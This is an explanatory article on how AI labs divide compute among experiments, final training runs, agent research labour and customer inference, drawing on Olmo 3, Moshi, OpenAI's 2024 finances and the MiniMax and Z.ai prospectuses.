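# How AI labs divide their compute among experiments, training and inference

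## What AI labs spend compute on, and why the division matters

Companies that develop large AI models use specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which they own or rent by the tens of thousands. The computing power of these chips, or compute, is one of an AI lab's largest costs. A lab needs compute to try out ideas, train the models it releases and respond to its users. As of 2026, it also needs compute to run AI agents that do part of the research.

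Development compute is everything that goes into making models. One part is the final training run, which produces a model the lab releases. Another is experiment compute, which covers the trials before that run, the generation of training data and the models that never come out. AI research labour, also part of development, means running models inside the lab as agents that write code, launch experiments and analyse results. Customer inference is the running of finished models for paying or free users. (Inference means using a model; training adjusts the numbers inside it, its weights.)

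Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that people who discuss the cost of a leading model often mean only the final training run. At the three companies they examined, OpenAI and the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai, that run took less than a quarter of development spending. The rest matters for competition, because a rival who learns which ideas worked can skip much of the work of finding them. It also bears on whether AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress without more chips.

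### From first idea to released model

The fullest public account of the compute used for one model family comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) added up the GPU-hours used to develop Olmo 3. The models come in two sizes (7 and 32 billion weights) and two versions, one that follows instructions directly and one that first writes out long reasoning.

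Such a project starts with small trials. To test a change to the mix of training text or the design of the network, a researcher trains small models with and without the change and compares them. Researchers call this an ablation. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open models, shows why reasoning alone isn't enough with the example of scientific papers, which look like ideal training text but can make a small model worse. Its rule is to change nothing until a test has shown that the change helps. Each successful change becomes part of the baseline for the next test, so some trials have to wait for others.

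An idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so labs repeat promising trials at larger sizes. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives these scaling tests as an example of why experiments need so much compute. Kyutai, a French lab, opened the logs of its speech model Moshi to outside researchers. Using these logs, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) found in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* that 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute, and that 19 runs out of more than 3,500 used 30%. Design and tuning took 71% of the project's compute, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, ablations and safety analyses 11%, and final training less than 4%.

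Labs also spend compute on synthetic data, which is text that existing models write for the new model to learn from. For Olmo 3, this took 4.9 million GPU-hours on a separate supercomputer, part of which went to removing problems that the model already solved too easily to learn from. Commercial labs also train models that they never release, and the cost of those models stays in the development budget.

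The final run is itself a chain of stages. Pretraining on trillions of tokens (word fragments) comes first, then mid-training on selected text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and a program scores its attempts. Morrison and colleagues give the following GPU-hours for all sizes and versions of Olmo 3, without the synthetic data:

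| Stage | All runs | Final runs | Share spent before the final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning: updating weights | 503,000 | 36,000 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | 910,000 | 80,000 | 91.3% |
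| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% |

Trials take a smaller share of compute in pretraining than in any later stage, but only because the final pretraining run is so large. Each later stage has its own settings to search through, and the search uses more than ten times as much compute as the final run. Trials also take a larger share when the model is a new kind. In Moshi, final runs accounted for 15.5% of the compute spent on the conventional text model at its core, but only 3.9% of the compute spent pretraining the new speech model.

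Both counts stop when the model is released and customer inference begins. The compute used for customer inference depends on how many people use the model and how long the answers are, so a popular model can keep using chips long after its training has ended. AI research labour takes place during all the earlier stages. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents, and sorts the work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents have taken on more of every kind of work, though high-level planning is still a minimal part of their output.

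### Where the categories run together

Reinforcement learning is a form of training, but most of its computation is inference. The model has to generate attempts before its weights can be updated, and for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model these averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. Generating them took 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to that model. The chips that update the weights were idle about three quarters of the time while they waited for attempts. A lab that classified its compute by type of calculation would count most of this work as inference, together with customer traffic and the generation of synthetic data. Ordinary training runs also include some inference. In Moshi's training run, periodic checks of the partly trained model used 10% of the compute.

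Agents also blur the line between experiments, training and inference. An agent that tests an idea uses inference to read old results and write code, then starts a training run, and then runs the trained model to score it. One lab might count all of this as AI research labour because an agent started it, while another might count only the agent's own tokens as labour and the rest as experiment compute. The two labs could therefore publish quite different shares for identical work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for public reporting, would have labs log the GPU-hours, chip type and kind of workload for every job, with separate categories for research and development, external inference, internal inference and monitoring.

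### Dollars, chip-hours and arithmetic

Published figures come in three units. Dollars measure what the lab pays. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, so eight GPUs working for ten hours make 80 GPU-hours. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the arithmetic actually done. What connects them is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. Denain and Wu convert one unit into another with this formula:

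cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chip, which peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would need about 1.1 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $2.2 million. At 10% utilisation, the run would need 2.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million.

An activity's share of spending can also differ from its share of computation, because utilisation varies. Suppose a lab spends $80 million on experiments at 15% utilisation and $20 million on a final run at 30%, on the same chips at the same price. The final run accounts for a fifth of the spending but a third of the FLOP. Experiments probably have lower utilisation at real labs too, since they involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting, while engineers tune a final run to keep its chips busy. A budget in dollars therefore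 tends to overstate the share of a lab's computation that goes into experiments.

Nobody outside the labs knows well how large the gap is. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they use 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix, a difference that could multiply the estimated cost of the same run several times. Olmo 3 gives a rough idea of how much chip-hours can leave out. In the reinforcement learning of its larger instruction-following model, generating attempts took the same number of GPU-hours as updating weights but used 4.7 times as much energy.

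Chip-hours on different kinds of chips should not be added together either. Morrison and colleagues keep the synthetic-data hours separate because they came from AMD chips, which are not comparable with the Nvidia H100s used for everything else. Including them would lower the final runs' share from 18% to 11%. Dollar figures can also be incompatible. OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at API prices, the rates outside customers pay. This is not what the use costs the lab, so it should not be added to a cloud bill.

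Percentages can have different denominators even when they use the same unit. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), an earlier Olmo study, put the impact of development at about 50% of that of training, or about a third of the total. The 2026 paper repeats the figure as half of the total. By the original wording, development's share rose from about a third to 82%, a steeper rise than the 2026 paper reports.

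### The dispute over what limits progress

One side of the dispute expects that if AI systems could do everything a human AI researcher does, progress would accelerate sharply even without more chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a lab could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They would look for better architectures, training methods and data, all of which get more performance out of existing hardware. The improved models would then be better researchers, and this loop would not depend on building new chip factories.

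The other side replies that ideas have little value until someone tests them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that labs need both researchers to come up with experiments worth running and compute to find out which ideas work. If a lab had a thousand times more researchers but the same number of chips, the main effect would be a longer wait to run experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out an economic version of this objection, in which the pace of progress levels off at about 30 times the present rate, however many AI researchers a lab adds.

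Much depends on how far abundant labour can reduce the compute needed for experiments, by choosing them better, learning from smaller ones or stopping hopeless ones early. The Moshi logs give some sense of the possible savings. Researchers who never wrote a bug or launched a useless run would have saved almost 14% of the compute, a useful gain but far from an explosive one. Design and tuning used 71%, which leaves much more room for savings, but the logs don't show how much of that better judgement would have made unnecessary.

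A lab's budget is evidence of whether research labour can replace experiments, because its managers choose how to divide the money and see results that outsiders do not. They can put the next million dollars into salaries, agents, experiments, a longer final training run or capacity for customers. If they keep buying compute for experiments while research labour gets cheaper, they presumably expect the experiments to be worth the money. If labour could easily replace experiments, one would expect the experiment share to shrink instead. Tadepalli similarly argues that a lab whose researchers became faster would have a strong incentive to buy more development compute to match.

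Budgets are limited evidence in this dispute. They show how much a lab spends on experiments in total, while the dispute is about how much one more experiment, or one more researcher, would add. Labs also commit to chips long before they know how they will use them, and they have customers to serve, so their budgets reflect more than the value of experiments. More seriously, every budget so far comes from a lab in which people set the research priorities, and may be a poor guide to a lab with a million automated researchers.

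### Which figures deserve the most trust

Audited accounts are the most reliable source because an outside auditor has examined the records behind them. They are also the least informative about research, because the line for research and development combines the costs of failed trials and final training runs.

The next source is prospectuses, the documents companies publish before selling shares to the public. They contain audited accounts and management's breakdowns, and a company that misleads investors in one risks legal action. Denain and Wu call such disclosures their best source so far. They still need careful reading. For example, the compute figure in Z.ai's prospectus covers fees to outside providers but omits the hardware the company owns.

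Company measurements rank third. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company now reports, and OpenAI has published charts of its researchers' use of agents. Nobody else has data this detailed or this recent. But the company chooses the categories and the period, and outsiders can check little of the data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group had unusually deep access to Anthropic's research, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The Olmo and Moshi counts are also company measurements, and are more open, but they come from organisations far smaller than the leading labs.

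Leaked investor documents are less reliable because they reach the public second-hand and often contain forecasts. Outsiders know about OpenAI's 2024 spending from documents that investors saw in September of that year, when the last quarter was still a projection. Epoch AI based its breakdown on press reports of those documents. It does not know how OpenAI distinguished training from research, and the figures presumably exclude what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

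Outside analysts infer a training run's size from published model details, satellite images of data centres and assumed prices. The resulting ranges can be very wide. Epoch AI's high estimate for OpenAI's video model Sora Turbo is 100 times its low one. A lab's total compute is also hard to estimate because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes, labs rent much of what they use, so ownership records are not enough to determine the total.

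Many published shares combine these grades of evidence. For example, MiniMax's final-run share is an outside estimate of training costs divided by a spending total from a prospectus, and most of its uncertainty comes from the estimate.

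## OpenAI in 2024: most compute went to experiments

The best-known estimate of how a leading lab divides its compute is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch took OpenAI's compute spending from press reports, estimated from outside the company what the released models' final training runs cost, and attributed the rest of the development spending to experiments and other research. The result depends on a guess about accounting, a satellite-based cost estimate and an inference figure that other leaks contradict.

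### From investor documents to $7 billion

Journalists at The New York Times and The Information saw OpenAI's investor documents from September 2024. Fortune (2024), summarising the Times, reported that OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of $5 billion for the year. The loss excluded share-based pay, and computing power was the biggest cost. Epoch AI took three figures from these reports: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years".

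Amortising a cost means spreading it over several years' accounts instead of charging it all at once. If OpenAI amortises research compute over two years, a $1 billion charge in 2024 represents $2 billion of compute. The reports do not give the period, so Epoch assumes two years. On that assumption, development compute comes to $5 billion and all compute to $6.8 billion. OpenAI owned few chips in 2024, so this cloud bill covers practically all the compute it used.

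Doubling the $1 billion charge also assumes that all of it relates to 2024. If OpenAI had already been spreading its 2023 research costs in the same way, part of the charge would belong to 2023. For example, if research compute cost $500 million in 2023, the 2024 figure would be $1.5 billion instead of $2 billion.

### What the released models cost

A lab trains a model some months before releasing it, so Epoch counted models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. GPT-4.5 is by far the most expensive of them. There was more evidence about the size of its cluster and the length of the run than about its FLOP, so Epoch calculated the cost directly:

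cost = chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

This formula doesn't include utilisation, because a lab pays rent on a chip whether or not it is busy. The low and high inputs below are Epoch's 10th and 90th percentiles. The middle column uses geometric midpoints (the square root of low times high), which suit estimates that could be off by some factor.

| | Low | Midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|
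| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,200 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Chip-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.19 billion |

The chip count is based on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third party's estimate. Epoch thinks the run probably began in May and ended in September. The price range is centred on the usual rental rate of about $2.

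The lowest and highest results are much less likely than the individual inputs that produce them. If the three inputs vary independently, the chance that all of them fall at or below their 10th percentiles is one in a thousand. If they also follow log-normal distributions, the middle 80% of outcomes runs from about $205 million to $750 million. OpenAI may also have paid less than the market rate. According to *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Microsoft charged OpenAI around $10.30 an hour for a server with eight GPUs, or $1.29 per GPU, when the lowest public price was $1.71. Those were probably A100s, the generation before the H100, but a similar discount on newer GPUs would lower the cost of GPT-4.5.

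Epoch estimated FLOP for the other models and converted the estimates to dollars. The table below repeats that conversion with H100 chips at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, treating each group of models as a single item.

| Model | Epoch's range | Cost at midpoint | Cost at high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $50 million | $112 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP | $7 million | $22 million |
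| Sora Turbo (video) | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP | $22 million | $225 million |
| o-series reasoning models | 1% to 30% of their base models | $3 million | $40 million |
| Others, mainly GPT-4o updates | 1% to 100% of GPT-4o | $5 million | $112 million |

The midpoints add up to nearly $90 million. Adding GPT-4.5 brings the total to about $480 million, or 9.6% of $5 billion. Denain and Wu give the same share for OpenAI, compared with 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. On these figures, final runs took 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending and customer inference took 26%. Epoch's headline uses the word "experiments" for the remaining $4.5 billion, which is two thirds of OpenAI's compute spending.

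### Testing the $5 billion

If the $1 billion was the full amount OpenAI spent, development compute was $4 billion. If it was one year's share of a cost amortised over three years, development compute was $6 billion. Each additional year in the amortisation period adds $1 billion to the total.

Audited accounts that leaked in June 2026 limit how long this period could be. The newsletter writer Ed Zitron reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that research and development expenses were $7.81 billion in 2024, and he said the Financial Times had independently verified the documents. American accounting rules generally require companies to charge research costs in the year they incur them, even if they spread those costs over several years in a presentation to investors. A five-year period would imply $8 billion of development compute, which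 is more than the whole research budget. A four-year period would leave only $0.8 billion for researchers' pay, data and everything else.

The accounts are less useful for setting a lower limit. Total costs were $12.48 billion, about $3.8 billion more than the revenue and loss in the investor documents imply. Pay in shares, which the projected loss left out, could explain much of the gap, and a large part of it probably went to research staff. If the full $3.8 billion did, only about $4 billion of the research line would remain for compute, cash salaries and data together. In the following year, payments to Microsoft made up 55% of research and development expenses, and applying that ratio to 2024 gives a rough estimate of $4.3 billion for development compute. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgement on the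 leaked accounts until final versions are published for a share offering.

OpenAI evidently budgets for "training" and "research" separately, wherever it draws the line between them. The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* cites forecasts of $10 billion for training and $5 billion for research in 2026. The final runs in Epoch's estimate account for only 16% of the $3 billion for training in 2024, so most of what OpenAI called training must also have been something else, such as trial runs or models that it had not released. The finding about final runs therefore depends less on the amortisation guess than it first appears to. Final runs would be a minority even if the research line were zero and GPT-4.5 were at its highest cost, which would bring their share of the training line to 43%.

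The dollar figures may not reflect ordinary prices. The Decoder also notes that Microsoft appeared to offset some of OpenAI's cloud costs against its investment through credits. The credits matter little for the split if Microsoft applied the same rates to all work, but a great deal if it charged less for training than for inference.

### How much went to customers

Estimates of OpenAI's inference spending in 2024 differ by a factor of two. In July of that year, The Information put it at about $4 billion, with another $3 billion for training and data. The inference figure is based on a source quoted in Willison (2024), a person with knowledge of the servers who described a cluster equivalent to 350,000 A100s, about 290,000 of which were running ChatGPT. At $1.29 per chip-hour, the entire cluster would cost $3.9 billion a year and the ChatGPT part $3.3 billion, so the $4 billion looks like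 the cost of the whole cluster.

More than 80% of those chips were serving ChatGPT, but the DeepLearning.AI item describes the cluster as the one allocated to inference. The percentage therefore probably doesn't apply to OpenAI's compute as a whole or contradict Epoch's headline. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, for example, on H100s in Arizona.

By October, reports on the investor documents gave a much lower figure for inference. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position* lists $2 billion for inference, $3 billion for training, $700 million for salaries and $500 million for data. Epoch uses $1.8 billion for inference, which it finds plausible because it would leave a margin of about 50% on revenue of $3.7 billion.

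Another leak then supported the higher estimate. In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, Zitron published what he identified as OpenAI's inference spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It rose each quarter of 2024, from $547 million to $748 million, $1.005 billion and $1.467 billion, for a total of $3.77 billion. The investor documents could only project the fourth quarter, but a poor projection cannot explain the difference, because spending in the first three quarters alone came to $2.3 billion.

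If all $3.77 billion went to serving customers and OpenAI spent another $5 billion on development, the share of its compute spending that went to experiments falls from 66% to 52%. If it spent only $4 billion on development, that share falls to 45%, and customer inference becomes the largest item.

The $3.77 billion Azure bill appears to cover more than serving customers. OpenAI's audited cost of revenue for 2024, which normally includes the cost of serving paying users, was $2.65 billion, over a billion less than the bill. The gap is clearer in 2025, when Azure inference reached $8.67 billion in nine months, but the audited accounts for the full year put only about $6.6 billion of payments to Microsoft under cost of revenue, sales and administration. If both leaks are accurate, OpenAI booked at least $2 billion of inference as research and development. This could happen if Azure classified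 work by type of calculation and so counted synthetic data and reinforcement learning attempts as inference. Part of the $3.77 billion would then already be included in the $5 billion, and adding the two would count it twice.

Estimates of OpenAI's chip fleet, though uncertain, also fit a 2024 compute bill of $6.8 billion better than one of $8.8 billion ($5 billion for development plus $3.77 billion for customers). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the fleet grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 386,000 over 2024. That would have supplied between 1.9 and 2.1 billion H100-hours, depending on how evenly the fleet grew. A bill of $6.8 billion comes to $3.20 to $3.60 per H100-hour, which is plausible for a mixture of H100s at about $2 and A100s, which at OpenAI's reported rate cost about $4.10 for the same amount of computation. A bill of $8.8 billion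 comes to $4.10 to $4.70, so the fleet would have to consist almost entirely of A100s, or cost even more than they did.

The table shows how these changes affect the shares. "Remainder" means development compute minus the final runs of released models. In the row for the audited accounts, the entire cost of revenue counts as customer inference, and the development figure is the $4.3 billion estimate.

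| Assumption | Development | Customer inference | Final runs as share of development | Remainder as share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate | $5.0bn | $1.8bn | 10% | 66% |
| Research compute not doubled | $4.0bn | $1.8bn | 12% | 61% |
| Research compute tripled | $6.0bn | $1.8bn | 8% | 71% |
| GPT-4.5 at $1.19bn | $5.0bn | $1.8bn | 26% | 55% |
| GPT-4.5 at $1.19bn, research not doubled | $4.0bn | $1.8bn | 32% | 47% |
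| Audited accounts | $4.3bn | $2.7bn | 11% | 55% |
| Azure bill added to Epoch's development figure | $5.0bn | $3.8bn | 10% | 52% |
| Azure bill, research not doubled | $4.0bn | $3.8bn | 12% | 45% |
| Azure bill, total kept at $6.8bn | $3.0bn | $3.8bn | 16% | 38% |

Final runs account for less than a third of development spending in every row. They would exceed 40% only if every released model were at the high end of its range and development spending were cut to $4 billion. It is also fairly certain that OpenAI spent more on development than on serving customers. This holds in every row except the last, where development spending equals the reported training spending and leaves nothing for research.

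Experiments likely took most of OpenAI's *total* compute, though this is less certain. The claim holds in six of the nine rows, often by a narrow margin. It would be weaker if Microsoft's own use of OpenAI's models were counted, which Epoch suspects was significant but cost less than OpenAI's own inference. If it had cost the same, $1.8 billion, counting it would lower the remainder from 66% to 53%. Whether to count it depends on the question, since Microsoft, not OpenAI, decided how to use those chips.

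Epoch AI has described this finding with varying confidence. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes the claim that most of the compute fleet ran experiments, rather than inference or training runs, to media reports. Those reports give no figure for experiments and list $3 billion under training. They also give amounts in dollars, which are a poor guide to how many chips were used for each purpose when the fleet mixes two generations of chips. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* is more careful, leaving OpenAI out of a comparison of company costs because the reports on its finances were "less clear-cut".

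### What the remainder contains

No source gives a measured figure for OpenAI's experiments in 2024. The dataset from which Epoch drew the spending figures has two categories for compute, one for inference and one for research and development, including model training (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025, *AI Companies Documentation*). "Experiments" here means what is left of the second category after subtracting an estimate of the final training runs.

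Denain and Wu expect the remainder to include basic research, trials, synthetic data and unreleased models. Because it is calculated by subtraction, it also includes compute that few people would call experimental. For example, it includes the cost of any final training run in late 2024 for a model released after March 2025, since such runs fall outside Epoch's window. It also includes the cost of idle chips. If OpenAI kept the GPT-4.5 cluster from October to December, after the run had probably ended, the rent at the midpoint size and price would have been about $300 million. The method assigns all of that to the remainder, whether the chips were idle or in use. The remainder also includes researchers' own use of models, which was presumably small in 2024, but the sources give no way to separate it from experiment compute.

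A residual also includes the errors in every figure used to calculate it. A $1 billion error in the research figure would change the residual by $1 billion, twice the estimated cost of all the final runs. Better evidence about GPT-4.5 would do little to reduce that uncertainty.

What the $4.5 billion was spent on matters more than the exact total in the dispute over what limits progress. One abandoned model as large as GPT-4.5 would account for about $390 million, so a handful of large failures could make up much of the rest. In that case, better judgement about which large runs to attempt might save a lab a great deal of compute. But the same money could also have paid for many thousands of small trials, and then the savings would have to come from making the trials smaller or fewer. OpenAI's 2024 figures cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

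## MiniMax and Z.ai: figures from two stock-market prospectuses

MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in early January 2026. Their prospectuses disclosed what they had paid for computing power used in research and development, whereas outsiders had to piece together OpenAI's total development spending. In March 2026, Denain and Wu combined the two companies' totals with their own estimates of what the released models' final training runs had cost.

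| | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Stated spending period | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Release dates of the models counted | January to December 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Development compute | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs as share of development compute | 22.6% | 12.3% |

Neither prospectus covered the whole of 2025, so Denain and Wu used the most recent twelve months available. As in the OpenAI estimate, they matched spending to models released one quarter later. The exact lag makes little difference. MiniMax paid about $38 million for development compute in the last quarter of 2024 and an average of $47 million a quarter in 2025. If its spending held steady after that, moving the window by three months would change its share by about one percentage point.

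### What the companies counted

MiniMax's accounts have a single line for cloud services related to training. It covers foundation model training, architecture experiments, large-scale evaluation and early prototypes. The line should include nearly all of the company's development compute, because MiniMax rents its chips. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, it has no training clusters of its own. This is consistent with its balance sheet, which showed only $1.1 million of property and equipment in September 2025, all of it office equipment and improvements to rented premises.

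MiniMax records inference costs separately, under cost of sales. The table combines the company's figures with the $38 million that Epoch AI gives for inference in 2025.

| | Development compute | Customer inference | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $47.2 million | $4.1 million | 92% |
| 2024 | $140.6 million | $26.0 million | 84% |
| January to September 2025 | $142.4 million | $38 million | 79% |

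Development took a smaller share each year as sales grew, even though MiniMax kept spending more on it. The split between the two columns is approximate because the company's software moves chips between training and inference as needed. MiniMax also uses AI agents to help write software but does not list their compute separately, so compute for AI research labour cannot be distinguished from experiment compute here.

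By Epoch AI's count, Z.ai spent $183 million on compute for development and $9 million on compute for inference in the first half of 2025, so development took 95% of the total. The inference figure is a poor measure of how much people used Z.ai's models, because about 85% of the company's revenue came from models installed on customers' own hardware.

Z.ai's development figure of $216 million omits the hardware that the company owns. In 2024, depreciation on all the company's property and equipment, including offices, was 270 million yuan (about $38 million), which gives an idea of how large the omission could be. Adding the whole amount to the development figure would lower the final runs' share from 12.3% to 10.5%, because the estimate for final runs already includes all their computation, whoever owned the chips.

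### Estimating the final runs

For most models, Denain and Wu converted the FLOP count in Epoch AI's database to dollars by dividing it by the FLOP that a chip performs in an hour and multiplying by the chip's hourly price. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour at 25% utilisation. A run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore takes 3.37 million chip-hours and costs about $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu assume a lower utilisation than Epoch AI normally does because the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and links between chips.

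Nobody outside the companies knows the real utilisation or price, so the calculation uses a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks a utilisation, a price and, for models with little published information, a FLOP count at random from plausible ranges, then calculates the cost of all the final runs. It does this 50,000 times. The median result is the estimate, and the spread shows the uncertainty. For pretraining, utilisation and price follow log-normal distributions, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 15% and 35% for utilisation and $1.50 and $3.00 for price. With these inputs, the run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP has a median cost of $7.8 million, and 90% of the results fall between about $3.9 million and $15.8 million.

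Each round applies the same utilisation and price to every model. If each model had its own values, overestimates of some models' costs would partly cancel underestimates of others, and the total would look more certain. Shared values are better here because whatever makes one estimate wrong, such as an unusually good rental price, probably affects the others too.

The article gives two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. At the ranges' geometric midpoints, the same work costs 3.2 times as much under the appendix's range. The published shares are probably based on the appendix's range, because the appendix describes the simulation in more detail. If so, using the main text's range instead would make the final runs cheaper and their share smaller.

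The difference could be larger in the reverse case, where the published shares use the range in the main text but the appendix is closer to the truth. Z.ai's share would still be at most 39%, even if its final runs were entirely reinforcement learning. MiniMax's share would pass 50% only if reinforcement learning made up more than 56% of the cost of its final runs. That is unlikely, because a single video model accounts for about 40% of that cost, so nearly all the rest would have to be reinforcement learning. The discrepancy therefore affects the exact percentages but not the finding that final runs are a minority of development spending.

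### One video model and a mismatched total

Denain and Wu estimate that the final training run of the video model, Hailuo 02, cost $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business. This is a fairly weak check, because a model that was inexpensive to train can also bring in a lot of revenue.

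Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with an interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Uncertainty about price and utilisation alone would make the interval almost as wide, so better information about the size of the other models would hardly narrow it. The 12.2% understates the share for those models, because it excludes Hailuo's final run but still counts Hailuo's experiments in the development total. If Hailuo accounted for the same share of development compute as of revenue, the share for the other models would be about 18%.

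The article's total of $141 million is also wrong, because it is the figure for calendar year 2024 and not for the stated period. MiniMax spent $140.6 million on development compute in 2024, $103.1 million of it in the first nine months, which leaves $37.5 million for the last quarter. Adding the $142.4 million for January to September 2025 gives about $180 million for the stated period.

The 22.6% is still probably right. If Hailuo's $18 million is about 40% of the cost of the final runs, those runs cost about $45 million. A share of 22.6% implies $41 million on a total of $180 million, but only $32 million on a total of $141 million. Since $41 million is closer to $45 million, the calculation seems to have used the correct total of $180 million, even though the text gives the wrong one. If it did use $141 million, the corrected share would be about 18%. The cost of Hailuo is a larger source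 of uncertainty. On a total of $180 million, the low estimate for Hailuo would put MiniMax's share at about 15% and the high estimate would put it at about 41%.

Z.ai's total has a similar problem. If the company spent $183 million on development compute in the first half of 2025, as Epoch AI reports, only $33 million of the $216 million is left for the second half of 2024. Yet Z.ai's research and development expenses in those six months were about $186 million, and it is hard to see what besides compute could account for most of that. The two sources may define compute differently. But perhaps the $216 million, too, is for calendar year 2024, since it is 71% of the research expenses for that year given in Z.ai's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, close to the 74% that MiniMax spent on compute in 2024.

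If so, and if the published share was based on it, 12.3% is too high. Z.ai's total R&D expenses for the stated twelve months were about $407 million, so the share could be as low as 6.5%.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

Denain and Wu use the shares to examine a hypothesis about catch-up growth. A frontier lab has to spend heavily to find out which of many plausible research directions work at scale. A follower can learn much of this from papers, rumours and the behaviour of leading models. It can also train on text that those models generate, which is often called distillation. Just knowing that something is possible can help too. A follower should therefore need fewer experiments, and final runs should take up a larger share of its development compute.

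MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction when compared with OpenAI's roughly 10%. Anthropic has also said that MiniMax ran a distillation campaign against its Claude models and extracted more than 13 million exchanges. Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't clearly fit. Its model GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which is a hint that Z.ai also learned from Claude, but GLM-5 could have picked this up from AI-written text on the web. GLM-5 also came out after the period that the 12.3% covers.

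Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and it may be weaker than they suggest. MiniMax stands out mainly because of Hailuo 02, whose cost is uncertain by a factor of ten. Without it, MiniMax and Z.ai have almost the same share. OpenAI's share could be anywhere from 8% to 32%, depending on assumptions about its accounts, and that range includes the shares of both Chinese companies.

The share is also a poor test of the hypothesis, because copying can reduce the compute needed for the final run as well. Olmo 3, for example, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, and distillation was part of the method. If a follower halves the compute it uses for both experiments and the final run, the share stays the same.

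MiniMax spent about $140 million on development compute apart from final training runs, and Z.ai spent about $190 million. Those amounts are 3% and 4% of the $4.5 billion estimated for OpenAI in 2024. Yet Frost & Sullivan, Z.ai's industry consultant, ranked the company's GLM-4.5 third in the world on an average of twelve benchmarks in July 2025. Developers can tune a model for well-known benchmarks, and OpenAI also paid for research that those benchmarks do not measure. Even so, it is hard to explain how Z.ai ranked so high with so little experiment compute unless it benefited from what others had already discovered.

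In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI argues that copying saves less than people think. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so borrowed ideas have not removed the need for experiments. Copying also takes time. An academic team needed seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, and its version scored about 80% on an accuracy measure, compared with 90% for the original. Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

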